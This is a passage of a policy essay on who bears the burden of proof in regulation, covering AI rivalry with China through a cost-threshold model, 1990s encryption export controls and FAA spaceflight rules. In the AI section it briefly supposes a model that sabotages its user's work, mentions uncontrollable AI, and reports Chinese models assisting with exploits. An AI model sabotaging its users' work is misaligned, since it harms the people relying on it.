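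How much those three months matter depends on whether leads compound. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain advantages that others could not overcome. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. But a compounding lead would widen over time, and the best Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023. That could change if AI begins to speed up AI research much more for the leader than for its followers.

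Thierer's testimony is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If China could erase a comfortable American lead in ten months, leads do not last. He answers that America must therefore move faster, which is reasonable, but the benefit is then only a few months' advantage that has to be won repeatedly. That is a small gain in return for permanently giving up a safety rule.

Chips may give a longer-lasting advantage than models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions, and trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A rule about testing models before release would leave an advantage in chips largely intact.

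### The rival's restraint

Thierer argued that China could not be trusted to hold back, citing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. After R1 appeared, David Sacks wrote that President Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, which he said it "obviously" would not.

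China had imposed binding rules on its companies a year and a half earlier, including the security assessment that held up Baidu. But competition softened those rules. Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the technology. So Chinese officials apparently face a similar argument from rivalry, and they responded by trimming their rules rather than abandoning them.

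The Chinese rules, however, are largely about content and require services to uphold "core socialist values". The evidence on dangerous capabilities favors Thierer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without objecting. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone running it on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

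The third premise is therefore roughly true for the risks that concern most people who want rules on frontier models, but its implications are less clear. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969 and still won the Cold War despite Soviet cheating. A rival's bad faith is a good reason not to rely on the rival's promises. Restraint would be ruinous only if the restrained technology were decisive, so the argument again depends on the value of a lead.

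### Weighing the two losses

Thierer and Abiri disagree most about the fourth premise. Thierer fears that much of the world will gradually come to depend on AI shaped by an authoritarian government. Abiri sorts the dangers of deregulation by when they would arrive, following a scheme that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented to the Senate in 2023. Cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation come first, then help with biological weapons for groups with modest resources, and finally AI that nobody can control.

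Abiri argues that a country dropping its safeguards is likely to arm its rivals, because what developers build soon spreads to others. In 2023, someone stole internal information about OpenAI's technology, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked and became the basis for many new models. Developers also openly released about two-thirds of that year's new foundation models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

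A supporter of deregulation can use the same evidence to argue that an American rule only postpones the danger if a Chinese company will publish a comparable model a few months later. The delay may still be useful, for example if software makers use it to fix flaws. Some dangerous skills also spread more slowly than general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks, although it had tied one of them in a popularity ranking.

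Amodei accepted parts of both positions. In the same testimony, he warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and opposed an American pause because it would hand power to adversaries. Someone who believes both things cannot judge a rule only by which loss sounds worse, because the answer also depends on how likely each loss is and whether the rule would cause one while preventing the other.

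### The threshold

A simple calculation shows what the premises do to the standard of proof. Suppose that a regulator must either restrict a system or allow it, without knowing whether it is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, C the cost of restricting a safe system, and H the harm of allowing a dangerous one. Restricting the system has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the regulator has made a mistake only if the system was safe. Allowing it has an expected cost of pH. The regulator does better by restricting when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

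p > C / (C + H).

If C is 1 and H is 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the regulator should act on a 10 percent chance of danger. If a needless restriction and a missed danger did equal harm, the threshold would be 0.50, which corresponds to the "more likely than not" standard that Justice Stevens set for benzene.

The calculation can also include a rivalry cost R, the loss from falling behind, set here at 8. In the first case, the country incurs R only if the restricted system was safe, because a dangerous one, such as a model that would have sabotaged its user's work, would have given it no useful advantage. R then adds to C, and the threshold is (1 + 8) / (1 + 8 + 9), or 0.50.

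Suppose instead that the country loses R whenever it restricts a system, because even a dangerous model would have kept it ahead. This might be true of a model that helps both the army and terrorists. The expected cost of restricting becomes (1 − p)C + R, and the threshold becomes (C + R) / (C + H), which is 0.90. If R rose to 9, as large as H, the threshold would reach 1, and the regulator would have no reason to restrict even a system it knew to be dangerous. People who say that national survival depends on the lead are in effect making R that large. Asking supporters of a rule for proof is then misleading, since no proof would be enough.

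Rivalry can also raise H. A rival could steal a dangerous system or turn it against its owner, as Abiri fears, and a hidden flaw does more damage when an enemy is looking for it. If rivalry multiplies the harm by nine, H becomes 81. The threshold for a cost that the country bears only on safe systems falls back to 9/90, or 0.10, its value without rivalry. The threshold for a cost that it bears every time falls to 9/82, or about 0.11.

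These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured R or H for a frontier model, but they show how each premise enters the calculation. The first two premises determine R. If a rule has only a one-in-four chance of making the country lose its lead, the expected R is 2 instead of 8, and the thresholds for H = 9 fall from 0.50 to 0.25 and from 0.90 to 0.30.

The third premise affects H. If the rival's systems would cause two-thirds of the harm anyway, the rule can prevent only a third of it, so the relevant H is 3 and the threshold is 0.25, even with no rivalry cost. This seems the best argument from rivalry against some rules, because it does not depend on the value of a lead. It applies best to the misuse of models that anyone can download. It hardly applies to a rule requiring a developer to protect its own models from theft, since a foreign company's carelessness does not make theft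 from an American company less harmful.

### Who brings the evidence

The threshold is how likely the danger must be before a restriction makes sense, but someone still has to find out how likely it is. Otherwise, the regulator has to use its initial estimate. Suppose that estimate is 0.30. Without rivalry, the threshold is 0.10, so the regulator blocks the system unless the developer provides reassuring evidence. If rivalry raises the threshold to 0.50, the regulator allows the system unless the government provides alarming evidence. In this case, rivalry does reverse the burden of proof, as Thierer wants.

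But it does so only for systems whose starting estimates fall between the two thresholds. A system with an estimate of 0.05 goes ahead with or without the rivalry, and one with an estimate of 0.60 waits either way. If the rivalry raises the harm and the loss from delay by the same factor, the threshold stays at 0.10 and no decision changes.

The duty to produce evidence is a separate matter, and rivalry can make it more valuable. A test is worth the losses it lets the regulator avoid. The table gives the value of a perfect test, in the same units as C, when the starting estimate is 0.30.

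| Assumption | Threshold | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (C = 1, H = 9) | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| R = 8, only when the restricted system was safe | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| R = 8, whenever a system is restricted | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| R = 8, only when safe, and H = 81 | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| R = 8, whenever restricted, and H = 81 | 0.11 | 6.3 |

In three of the four rivalry cases, testing is worth several times more than it would be without a rival, because both kinds of mistake are now worse or the harm has grown. The exception is the case with a threshold of 0.90, where blocking even a dangerous system is nearly as bad as releasing it, so knowing whether it is dangerous helps little. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than these figures, and they take time. In the second row, a testing rule makes sense only if the loss from delay is less than 2.7.

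Evidence will often be easiest to get from the developer, whatever the threshold is, so a government that takes the rivalry seriously could let companies release their models by default and still require test results. Thierer allowed for something similar in September 2025, when he told Congress that a national framework could include new transparency requirements and that federal standards bodies should oversee the safety of frontier models.

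## Encryption exports and proof of foreign availability

A restriction does little good if foreigners will supply the same thing anyway. Throughout the 1990s, Americans argued about whether this was true of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government limited exports of strong encryption because it wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. Software companies replied that such people could already buy it in other countries, so the limits mainly cost Americans sales. Export lawyers call this supply from other countries foreign availability. Outsiders could check part of the companies' argument by ordering the foreign product, which is unusual for a competitiveness argument. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, but it never accepted that foreign availability obliged it to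 do so.

### A license that officials could refuse

The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government published in 1977 and banks around the world adopted, used 56 bits. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but exports fell under one of two control lists. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which covered weapons and, until 1983, all encryption. The Commerce Department ran a list for dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

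Whether a product fell under the State Department's munitions list or the Commerce Department's list largely determined who had to justify what. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, compares the two systems. The State Department could refuse a license on grounds as general as the national interest, take as long as it liked, and choose whether to consider foreign products. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and needed specific grounds to refuse, such as a high likelihood that the goods would end up in a forbidden country. Exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge, and the law required it to consider whether foreign suppliers offered something substantially equivalent.

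By the early 1990s the State Department had transferred control over some encryption exports to the Commerce Department, including banking products and mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. By January 1997 decrypting one took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. A 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long to break, but general-purpose software that strong normally stayed on the State Department's Munitions List.

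The State Department relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which products needed a license, according to two export lawyers, Altman and McGlone, in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so the agency with the most to lose from strong encryption effectively judged the applications. Companies did not always learn why they were denied a license, since some of the reasons were classified. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications. Companies answered that they did not apply when officials had warned them that a product would be rejected, which would make the approval rate nearly meaningless.

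For other dual-use goods, the government had a regular procedure for testing claims of foreign availability. The Commerce Department's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (2001) required the foreign item to be similar in quality, including function, performance and service life, and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A technical advisory committee could certify availability on "reasonable evidence", meaning relevant and credible information. The stricter standard, "reliable evidence", also required the information to be dependable.

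In a later edition of the rules, BIS (2012) undertook to look for evidence itself, so the exporter did not have to gather all of it alone. BIS would draw on industry, foreign governments, trade fairs and intelligence agencies, then decide whether it had a sufficient basis for a finding either way. If it did not, the control presumably stayed. Encryption companies wanted at least a defined question, a modest standard of proof and an official who had to answer.

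### Buying the foreign products

In October 1993 the companies presented their evidence to a House subcommittee. Their witness, Stephen T. Walker, ran a computer security firm and spoke for the Software Publishers Association (*Testimony by Stephen T. Walker*, 1993). He had spent 22 years in the Defense Department, some of them at the NSA. The association's researchers had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, and 123 of them used DES. The researchers also ordered file-encryption programs from suppliers in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany, and a Russian one through a British distributor, and all of them arrived within days.

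This was strong evidence that the products existed and that an American could get them, but weaker evidence that buyers in countries that worried the NSA could. When the researchers tried to order the British program from a distributor in Bahrain, he told them they were outside his sales area. Walker inferred that European governments let their firms ship to most friendly countries with little paperwork, but called this a conjecture.

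The government responded at a meeting in July 1993, where an official said that the availability of foreign products was not enough and that the government needed to know their effect on the market. Walker objected that the Commerce Department, when it considered other goods, asked only for proof that a foreign product existed. He suspected that officials would always ask for more information in order to delay. The munitions rules did not prevent this, because they contained no standard that a company could meet.

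The official's question was still fair. The National Research Council found that very few foreign companies built encryption into the word processors, databases and other general software that most people used. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found none that did. Separate encryption programs were less convenient, so fewer people used them. The council's committee also read the manuals of some foreign programs and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum key length to zero. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American programs were better. The survey team had physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products on its list, which by then had more than 800 entries.

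The cost of the controls was much harder to establish. For 1993, one trade group cited known losses of $160 million, while another said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer who never invites an American firm to bid leaves no record of a lost sale, and one who buys elsewhere may do so because of price. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Commerce Department and NSA study found that the controls had reduced American firms' market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in seven others.

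So it was easy to check whether a rival product existed, but hard to check how much damage the rule did. Most competitiveness claims about AI don't even identify an existing rival product, since they concern a lead that a country might lose in future. The closest equivalent to the encryption check is to download a Chinese model and test it, as the US government's CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### The government's reply

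Officials conceded that some strong foreign products were on sale but said few people used them. As the Congressional Research Service recounts the argument, criminals who wrote their own encryption would still have to deal with banks and airlines. If those businesses used systems the government could unlock, investigators would see at least part of what the criminals were doing. Criminals had kept using telephones for decades even though they knew the police could tap them, because telephones were cheap and already there.

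This argument depends on how many people use strong encryption. The National Research Council gave the same reasoning for the official view of Pretty Good Privacy, a free American e-mail encryption program that had spread abroad. It explained that two copies overseas would be harmless but 20 million might not be. On this view, foreign products weakened the case for a control only to the extent that people used them.

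The committee agreed that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption, though it could not tell by how much. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where no law limited its use, so low use abroad could have been mostly due to indifference. The controls also could not restrict major powers that designed their own codes. The committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. It also concluded that people could debate the policy adequately in public, without classified information.

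In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move could have helped the companies, because the Export Administration Act, the law behind the Commerce Department's list, required officials to consider foreign availability. But in the White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996), Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. He determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that questions about foreign availability could not be open to "public disclosure or judicial review" without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but did not have to.

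The first determination made the companies' evidence irrelevant, because Clinton had already assumed that they were right about the products. The second kept a court from judging the remaining reasons. The government could therefore refuse exports without having to justify it, and it used that power to bargain. In the order's closing provisions, reprinted in *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Clinton allowed export controls to promote "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority. Under the new rule, published that December (Federal Register, 1996), companies could export encryption of any strength if it included key recovery. They could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they promised to develop it.

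A court had already declined to examine foreign availability under the old rules. The State Department had allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the computer code printed in it. Karn argued that the code was already widely available abroad. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington called this a foreign policy dispute and "not one into which this Court can or will delve".

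### SAFE and PROTECT

Supporters of looser controls in Congress tried to write the burden of proof into law. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act had 258 co-sponsors in 1999, more than half of the House. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original text would have given officials 15 days to confirm that a product worked as its maker described, after which they could not have required a license for a wide variety of products.

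Stronger encryption could have qualified for export in two ways. First, officials would have had to allow exports to any country that could already receive certain financial encryption, unless they had "substantial evidence" that someone would divert the product to military or terrorist use, modify it for such use or re-export it without permission. Second, they would have had to allow an export if a foreign supplier was already selling something comparable without effective restrictions. The exporter would have had to show foreign availability only under the second route. Under the first, the government would have needed evidence about the particular product and its destination, and a general worry about the spread of encryption would no longer have been enough. If courts had read "substantial evidence" as they do when reviewing agencies, officials would have needed solid support for their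 suspicion, but would not have had to show that it was more likely than not to be correct.

The House International Relations Committee lowered the standard for refusing specific exports from "substantial" to "credible" evidence and added grounds for refusal, such as drug smuggling. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees replaced the bill with versions that let the president block any encryption export as contrary to national security, without court review. Industry could still raise foreign availability before an advisory board, but the board could not release a product from export controls.

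The Senate's alternative, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act, relied much more on foreign availability. Senator John McCain's bill would have freed products with keys of up to 64 bits for export and eased the rules on stronger products for certain buyers. Exports of other strong products would have depended on a new board of officials and industry members. If the board found that a product was generally available, or that a comparable one would soon be available abroad, and the Commerce Secretary agreed, companies could export it after a brief review. A company could go to court if the Secretary rejected the board's finding, but not if the president overrode it on national security grounds.

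PROTECT therefore left the default in place for the strongest encryption and created a way to overturn it with evidence. SAFE came closer to reversing the default. PROTECT's test was easier to satisfy than the Commerce Department's ordinary one in one respect, since a forecast that a foreign product would soon appear could be enough, even though forecasts are harder to check than purchases.

The new evidence persuaded at least one cautious senator, John Kerry, a former prosecutor who sat on the Intelligence Committee. At a hearing in June 1999, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Kerry said he had hoped that American policy could slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad. He announced "a change of mind" and cited a new count by researchers at George Washington University, who had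 found 805 foreign products in 35 countries, 22 percent more than 18 months earlier. Of these, 167 used methods that experts considered too strong to break. An Estonian company was advertising "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." Kerry also thought it helped American security for people abroad to use American technology, which is close to the reason David Sacks later gave for selling AI chips widely.

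Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby, had paid for the count, which contained no evidence of how many people abroad used the products. But anyone who distrusted the lobby could repeat the work. For example, the researchers had found several strong encryption programs on the free disk with a French computer magazine on a newsstand.

### Bernstein and free speech

Daniel Bernstein made the government defend its licensing system against an argument that did not depend on whether foreign companies sold encryption programs. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. When the government told him he needed a license, he sued in 1995, arguing that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely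 allow under the First Amendment.

In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and then struck down first the State Department's rules and later the Commerce Department's as they applied to him. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The Congressional Research Service sets out the test, which the court took from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A licensing system for speech can survive only if the following conditions hold:

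- any restraint lasts for a specified period;
- a court can review it quickly;
- the censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and bears the burden of proof there.

The court ruled against the encryption rules. Officials had no firm deadlines for settling disputes among agencies, and an applicant who was refused a license could not go to court. Officials could refuse a license as inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a limit the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". The dissenting judge thought that source code is mainly a tool, which most people use to protect their messages, so rules on exporting it regulate conduct.

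The test reverses the burden more completely than either bill would have done. Under *Freedman*, officials have to start the case themselves and prove it, whereas SAFE would have let them refuse an export and wait for a challenge. But the ruling covered only encryption that counted as expression, and in September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In April 2000, after the new rules had taken effect, another appeals court ruled in a suit by an Ohio law professor named Peter Junger. It held that source code has First Amendment protection and that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural".

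### Why the government gave way

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would loosen its controls on encryption exports, and it issued the new rules on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers, except in seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a license to sell them other products. Exporters had to report many of their sales of stronger products.

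Congress passed neither bill and no final court ruling required the change, so the evidence for any one cause is the timing and content of the rules. The competitiveness campaign was probably the main cause of the change for commercial products. The administration opposed both bills, but a majority of the House had sponsored one, and a Senate committee had approved the other that June. Officials still did not adopt the campaign's legal test. The January rules mainly set conditions on the kind of product and the buyer, and exporters did not have to show that a foreign equivalent existed. The government had refused to accept foreign availability as a legal argument, but the argument seems to have worked politically as a reason to abandon the old default.

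Bernstein's influence is easiest to see in the provision of the final rules that freed source code published without royalties. An earlier draft had not done so, and both companies and privacy groups had objected. The appeals court sent Bernstein's case back to the original judges to reconsider under the new rules, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told him that he could post his code online. Concern about market share could not justify this change, since free software has no sales to lose, but the lawsuit gave officials a reason to make it. It is hard to know whether they would have made it anyway.

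The government's own plan, key recovery, had also failed. It needed other countries to cooperate, and in 1997 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. Canada, Germany, France and others then relaxed or dropped their own key recovery laws. In 1998 the administration stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to promise key recovery. That year an American company, Network Associates, arranged for a Swiss firm to write a new version of Pretty Good Privacy from a printed book, which was legal to export. A Dutch firm sold the new version. The Congressional Research Service histories of the dispute suggest that by then the controls were losing the government political support and achieving less, but they don't rank the causes.

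The table applies the five questions to encryption that was too strong for the earlier exemptions.

| Question | Before January 2000 | After January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No export without a license | Export to private buyers goes ahead after one technical review |
| Who brings evidence | The exporter; officials could keep their reasons secret | The exporter, who submits the product for review and reports many sales |
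| How strong | No fixed standard; officials could refuse on broad national security or foreign policy grounds | The product must pass the review; no proof of foreign availability needed |
| Who judges | The State Department, then from 1996 the Commerce Department, with the NSA and other agencies | The Commerce Department |
| How long it lasts | As long as the particular license or arrangement | One review covers the product, unless the government changes the rules |

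After 2000, the companies still had to bring evidence, but they no longer lost if officials remained unconvinced that strong encryption abroad was safe. Computer firms were satisfied with that, but the American Civil Liberties Union and other privacy groups kept asking for a statute, because a later administration could reverse the rules as easily as the Clinton administration had written them.

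## Commercial spaceflight and proof of past injury

To get permission to fly, an American rocket company must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the danger to people on the ground is below a numerical limit. For people on board, the burden of proof falls on the FAA, which may usually restrict a design or practice to protect them only after it has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Both rules often apply to the same flight. Congress adopted the rule for people on board in 2004 as a temporary measure and has extended it eight times since.

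### The risk to the public

Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, the Transportation Secretary, acting through the FAA, has 180 days to decide on a launch application. If officials miss the deadline, they must notify Congress, but the company still may not launch. According to a 2024 summary of the test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), operators must demonstrate that they can fly without endangering people and property not involved in the operation.

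The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* allows a company to launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches, and no member of the public faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. To find the expected number, engineers multiply the probability of each possible failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, then add up the results. If a rocket has a 2 percent chance of breaking up, and the debris would cause 0.005 casualties on average, the expected number is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, which is exactly the limit.

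A one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties also averages out to 0.0001 casualties, so operators must guard separately against accidents with many victims. They can use flight abort, which usually means destroying a rocket that strays off course. Otherwise, they must show either that no reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, or that the vehicle has proved reliable enough to satisfy the FAA.

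The company must use accurate data and statistically valid methods, and its results must match past accidents and tests or err toward caution. Proponents of safety cases for AI suggest similar numerical limits, but rocket engineers can check their calculations against past failed launches.

### The people on board

The same section of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary regulate the design and operation of launch vehicles to protect crew and passengers. But such rules must "be limited to restricting or prohibiting design features or operating practices" that, on licensed or permitted commercial flights, "have resulted in a serious or fatal injury" or contributed to an unplanned event that "posed a high risk" of one. When the FAA issues a rule, it must describe the injury or event.

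This wording excludes much of the evidence that an engineer would use. If a ground test, a computer model or the loss of a NASA space shuttle showed that a type of seal was dangerous, the FAA could not ban the seal on that basis, because none of these is a licensed commercial flight. OSHA had more freedom with benzene because it could draw on studies of other factories. The FAA's rule must also address the feature that failed, so a fuel tank explosion would not obviously allow the agency to require an escape system.

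Such evidence also accumulates slowly when few people fly. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counted 36 licensed or permitted suborbital launches with people on board, one of which ended in catastrophe. A flaw that destroyed one flight in 100 would have about a 70 percent chance of causing no accident in 36 flights. The provision on high-risk events helps only if there are warning signs before an accident.

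Companies must obtain passengers' informed consent, but they do not have to meet a safety standard or prove that passengers will be safe. They tell passengers in writing about the risks, the vehicle's safety record and the fact that the government has not certified it as safe, and the passengers agree in writing to fly. Some FAA rules on crew training, life support and cabin fires also protect people on board, but only because the agency counts the crew as part of the system that keeps the public safe.

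NASA requires much more when it buys seats for its own astronauts. A company must show, through an analysis of its spacecraft's design, that the chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. SpaceX, which has flown both NASA astronauts and private customers to orbit, had to give NASA this proof, but the FAA may not demand it for the private customers.

### The 2004 debate

Congress adopted the rule weeks after SpaceShipOne, a craft designed by Burt Rutan, showed that a private company could send people to space. In the House debate (*Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, Congressional Record, 2004), Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the science committee, called the likely customers "visionaries and daredevils and adventurers" who should not expect the government to protect them. He said the FAA could only guess whether an untested design was dangerous, and that regulating Rutan's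 craft, which had flown three times, as if it were a Boeing 747 would prevent it from ever becoming as mature as a 747.

Neither argument needs a foreign rival. Dana Rohrabacher, the bill's sponsor, made the competitiveness argument when he told members that a vote against the bill was "a vote to make sure that industry develops overseas instead of here", but he named no country that was ready to take the business. The threat was also weaker than it sounded, because FAA licensing covers launches by American citizens anywhere as well as launches from American territory. An American company could not escape the rules by moving its launch pad abroad, although a foreign competitor could operate without them.

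James Oberstar, a Minnesota Democrat, opposed the bill. He accused the FAA of a "tombstone mentality", meaning that it acted only after people had died, and asked whether the tickets would carry a disclaimer saying so. Rohrabacher answered that the FAA could also act after a dangerous event in which nobody died. The House passed the bill 269 to 110, according to SpaceNews, after passing an earlier version 402 to 1.

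Three months later, Oberstar (2005), in *Introducing a Bill to Enhance the Safety of Commercial Space Flight*, proposed that the FAA put minimum safety standards in every license while allowing for the "inherently risky nature of human space flight". He pointed out that close regulation of aircraft makers since the 1920s had not prevented the development of the jet. This is good evidence that safety rules and invention can coexist, but aircraft flew far more often than spacecraft, so officials could learn from accidents faster.

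### SpaceShipTwo

On October 31, 2014, SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites had built to carry Virgin Galactic's tourists, broke apart on a test flight over the Mojave Desert. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was injured. To protect the public, the FAA's permit had required a 1,250-foot safety zone around the craft during preparations and had confined the flight to restricted airspace.

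The crash met the condition in the 2004 law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Virgin Galactic crash may trigger more spaceflight regulation* (2014), the FAA would wait for the investigation before deciding whether to write new rules. The president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, said that the existing regulations had worked and that companies preferred nonbinding guidelines. Two months before the crash, the FAA had published such guidelines, which set no level of acceptable risk because doing so "may inadvertently limit innovation". Commercial aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, must prove that a failure that could bring down a plane would occur no more than once in a billion flights.

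The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Scaled Composites for failing to "consider and protect against" a single human error that could destroy SpaceShipTwo, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Scaled's Failure To Protect Against Human Error Led to Loss of SpaceShipTwo*. Eight of the board's ten recommendations concerned the FAA's space office. Scientific American reported that FAA managers had stopped some of their staff's safety questions from reaching Scaled Composites. In 2013 the FAA had also excused the company from some requirements on human and software errors, although the company had not asked it to.

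The FAA issued no new rule. The law allowed one but did not require it, and the board had not recommended new regulations. The crash is the only event that has met the law's condition, so the exception has never produced a regulation. The waiver also shows that a legal duty to prove safety is weaker if the agency excuses companies from parts of it.

The agency's mandate may contribute to this leniency. By law, the FAA must promote commercial launches as well as regulate them. Congress removed the agency's similar duty to promote airlines in 1996, after a prominent air accident. At a 2021 House hearing, a GAO official warned that the dual role in spaceflight could create a conflict of interest. Representative Brian Babin of Texas defended the dual role, saying it produced a balanced relationship between government and business.

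### Eight extensions

The 2004 law barred the FAA for eight years, until December 2012, from proposing rules unless an injury or a dangerous event justified them. Supporters call this the learning period, and others call it a moratorium. Congress extended it in 2012 to October 2015, and later to April 2016. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of November 2015 extended it to October 2023. Four short extensions followed, and in December 2024 Congress used a defense bill to set the present expiry date of January 1, 2028. Lawmakers described the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as temporary, but the spaceflight limit was first set at eight years and has been extended to 23.

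Even in 2028, the FAA will only be able to propose rules. In 2023 it estimated that a final rule would take about five years from that April, when it started work with an industry advisory committee. Unless the agency moves faster, passengers will keep flying under informed consent after the learning period ends.

In the 2015 act, Congress also told the FAA to report on how to measure whether the industry and the government were ready for regulation, and to commission an independent review. Congress did not define readiness, and the FAA's 2017 indicators, such as the size of the industry and its progress on voluntary standards, included no threshold for it. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, carried out the review with FAA funding. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that many of the indicators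 were too vague for a scientifically valid assessment. The researchers also could not assess companies' safety practices directly, because the companies treated them as proprietary.

The FAA had to make the case that the industry was ready, but the companies held the evidence and had no duty to share it. OSHA did not have this problem with benzene because it could order employers to monitor the air. Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the moratorium expire and giving the FAA more resources, but did not endorse any particular rule. The FAA agreed that the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium".

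The industry disagreed. The FAA's industry advisory committee said that readiness required flights to be "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades". The FAA and the industry also disagreed about voluntary standards, which companies wanted to develop before any regulation. The FAA suspected that companies had written so few standards partly because no regulation was coming. RAND's review partly supported the FAA, since it did not find that the moratorium itself had helped standards develop.

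The companies' best argument, made by a senior SpaceX executive, was that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and slow the development of technologies that would make flights safer. The FAA responded by planning rules that set a required level of performance and leave the design to the company. Some operators also worried that regulations would make them less competitive by forcing them to reveal trade secrets, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence for this.

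China came up mainly in complaints about licensing. At the U.S. Senate's *Promoting Safety, Innovation, and Competitiveness in U.S. Commercial Human Space Activities* (2023), a subcommittee hearing that October, Bill Gerstenmaier of SpaceX warned that regulation was slowing Starship, its giant new rocket, and could let China get ahead. In its written testimony, SpaceX (2023) called this a "pivotal time" for American leadership. Starship was not yet carrying people, so its delays came from rules protecting the public and the environment. Yet SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Warns Government Regulations Slowing Starship, Could Let China Get Ahead* (2023) reports that all the witnesses also wanted a longer learning period and that no senator disagreed.

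Spaceflight Now's *Commercial space companies say cut red tape* reported that Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic, which sell suborbital flights, supported SpaceX's position. The consultant Caryn Schenewerk, a former SpaceX employee, argued that existing FAA rules already protected crews and passengers. In separate testimony to the House science committee, Koller, a space policy specialist, said that the market's growing maturity reopened the question of whether the safety framework was sufficient. Much of the urgency at the Senate hearing came from competition with China, but no one there had to show that a passenger safety rule would help China.

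### The 2025 order

In his August 2025 order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that new space industries and defense systems should be "pioneered in America rather than by our adversaries". He told the Transportation Secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" the launch regulations that protect the public, and to consider which requirements to drop for vehicles with a flight abort system. He also wanted an adviser on innovation and deregulation in the Secretary's office and a political appointee to run the FAA's space office. The order itself did not change the limits in the regulations or who had to prove that a launch met them.

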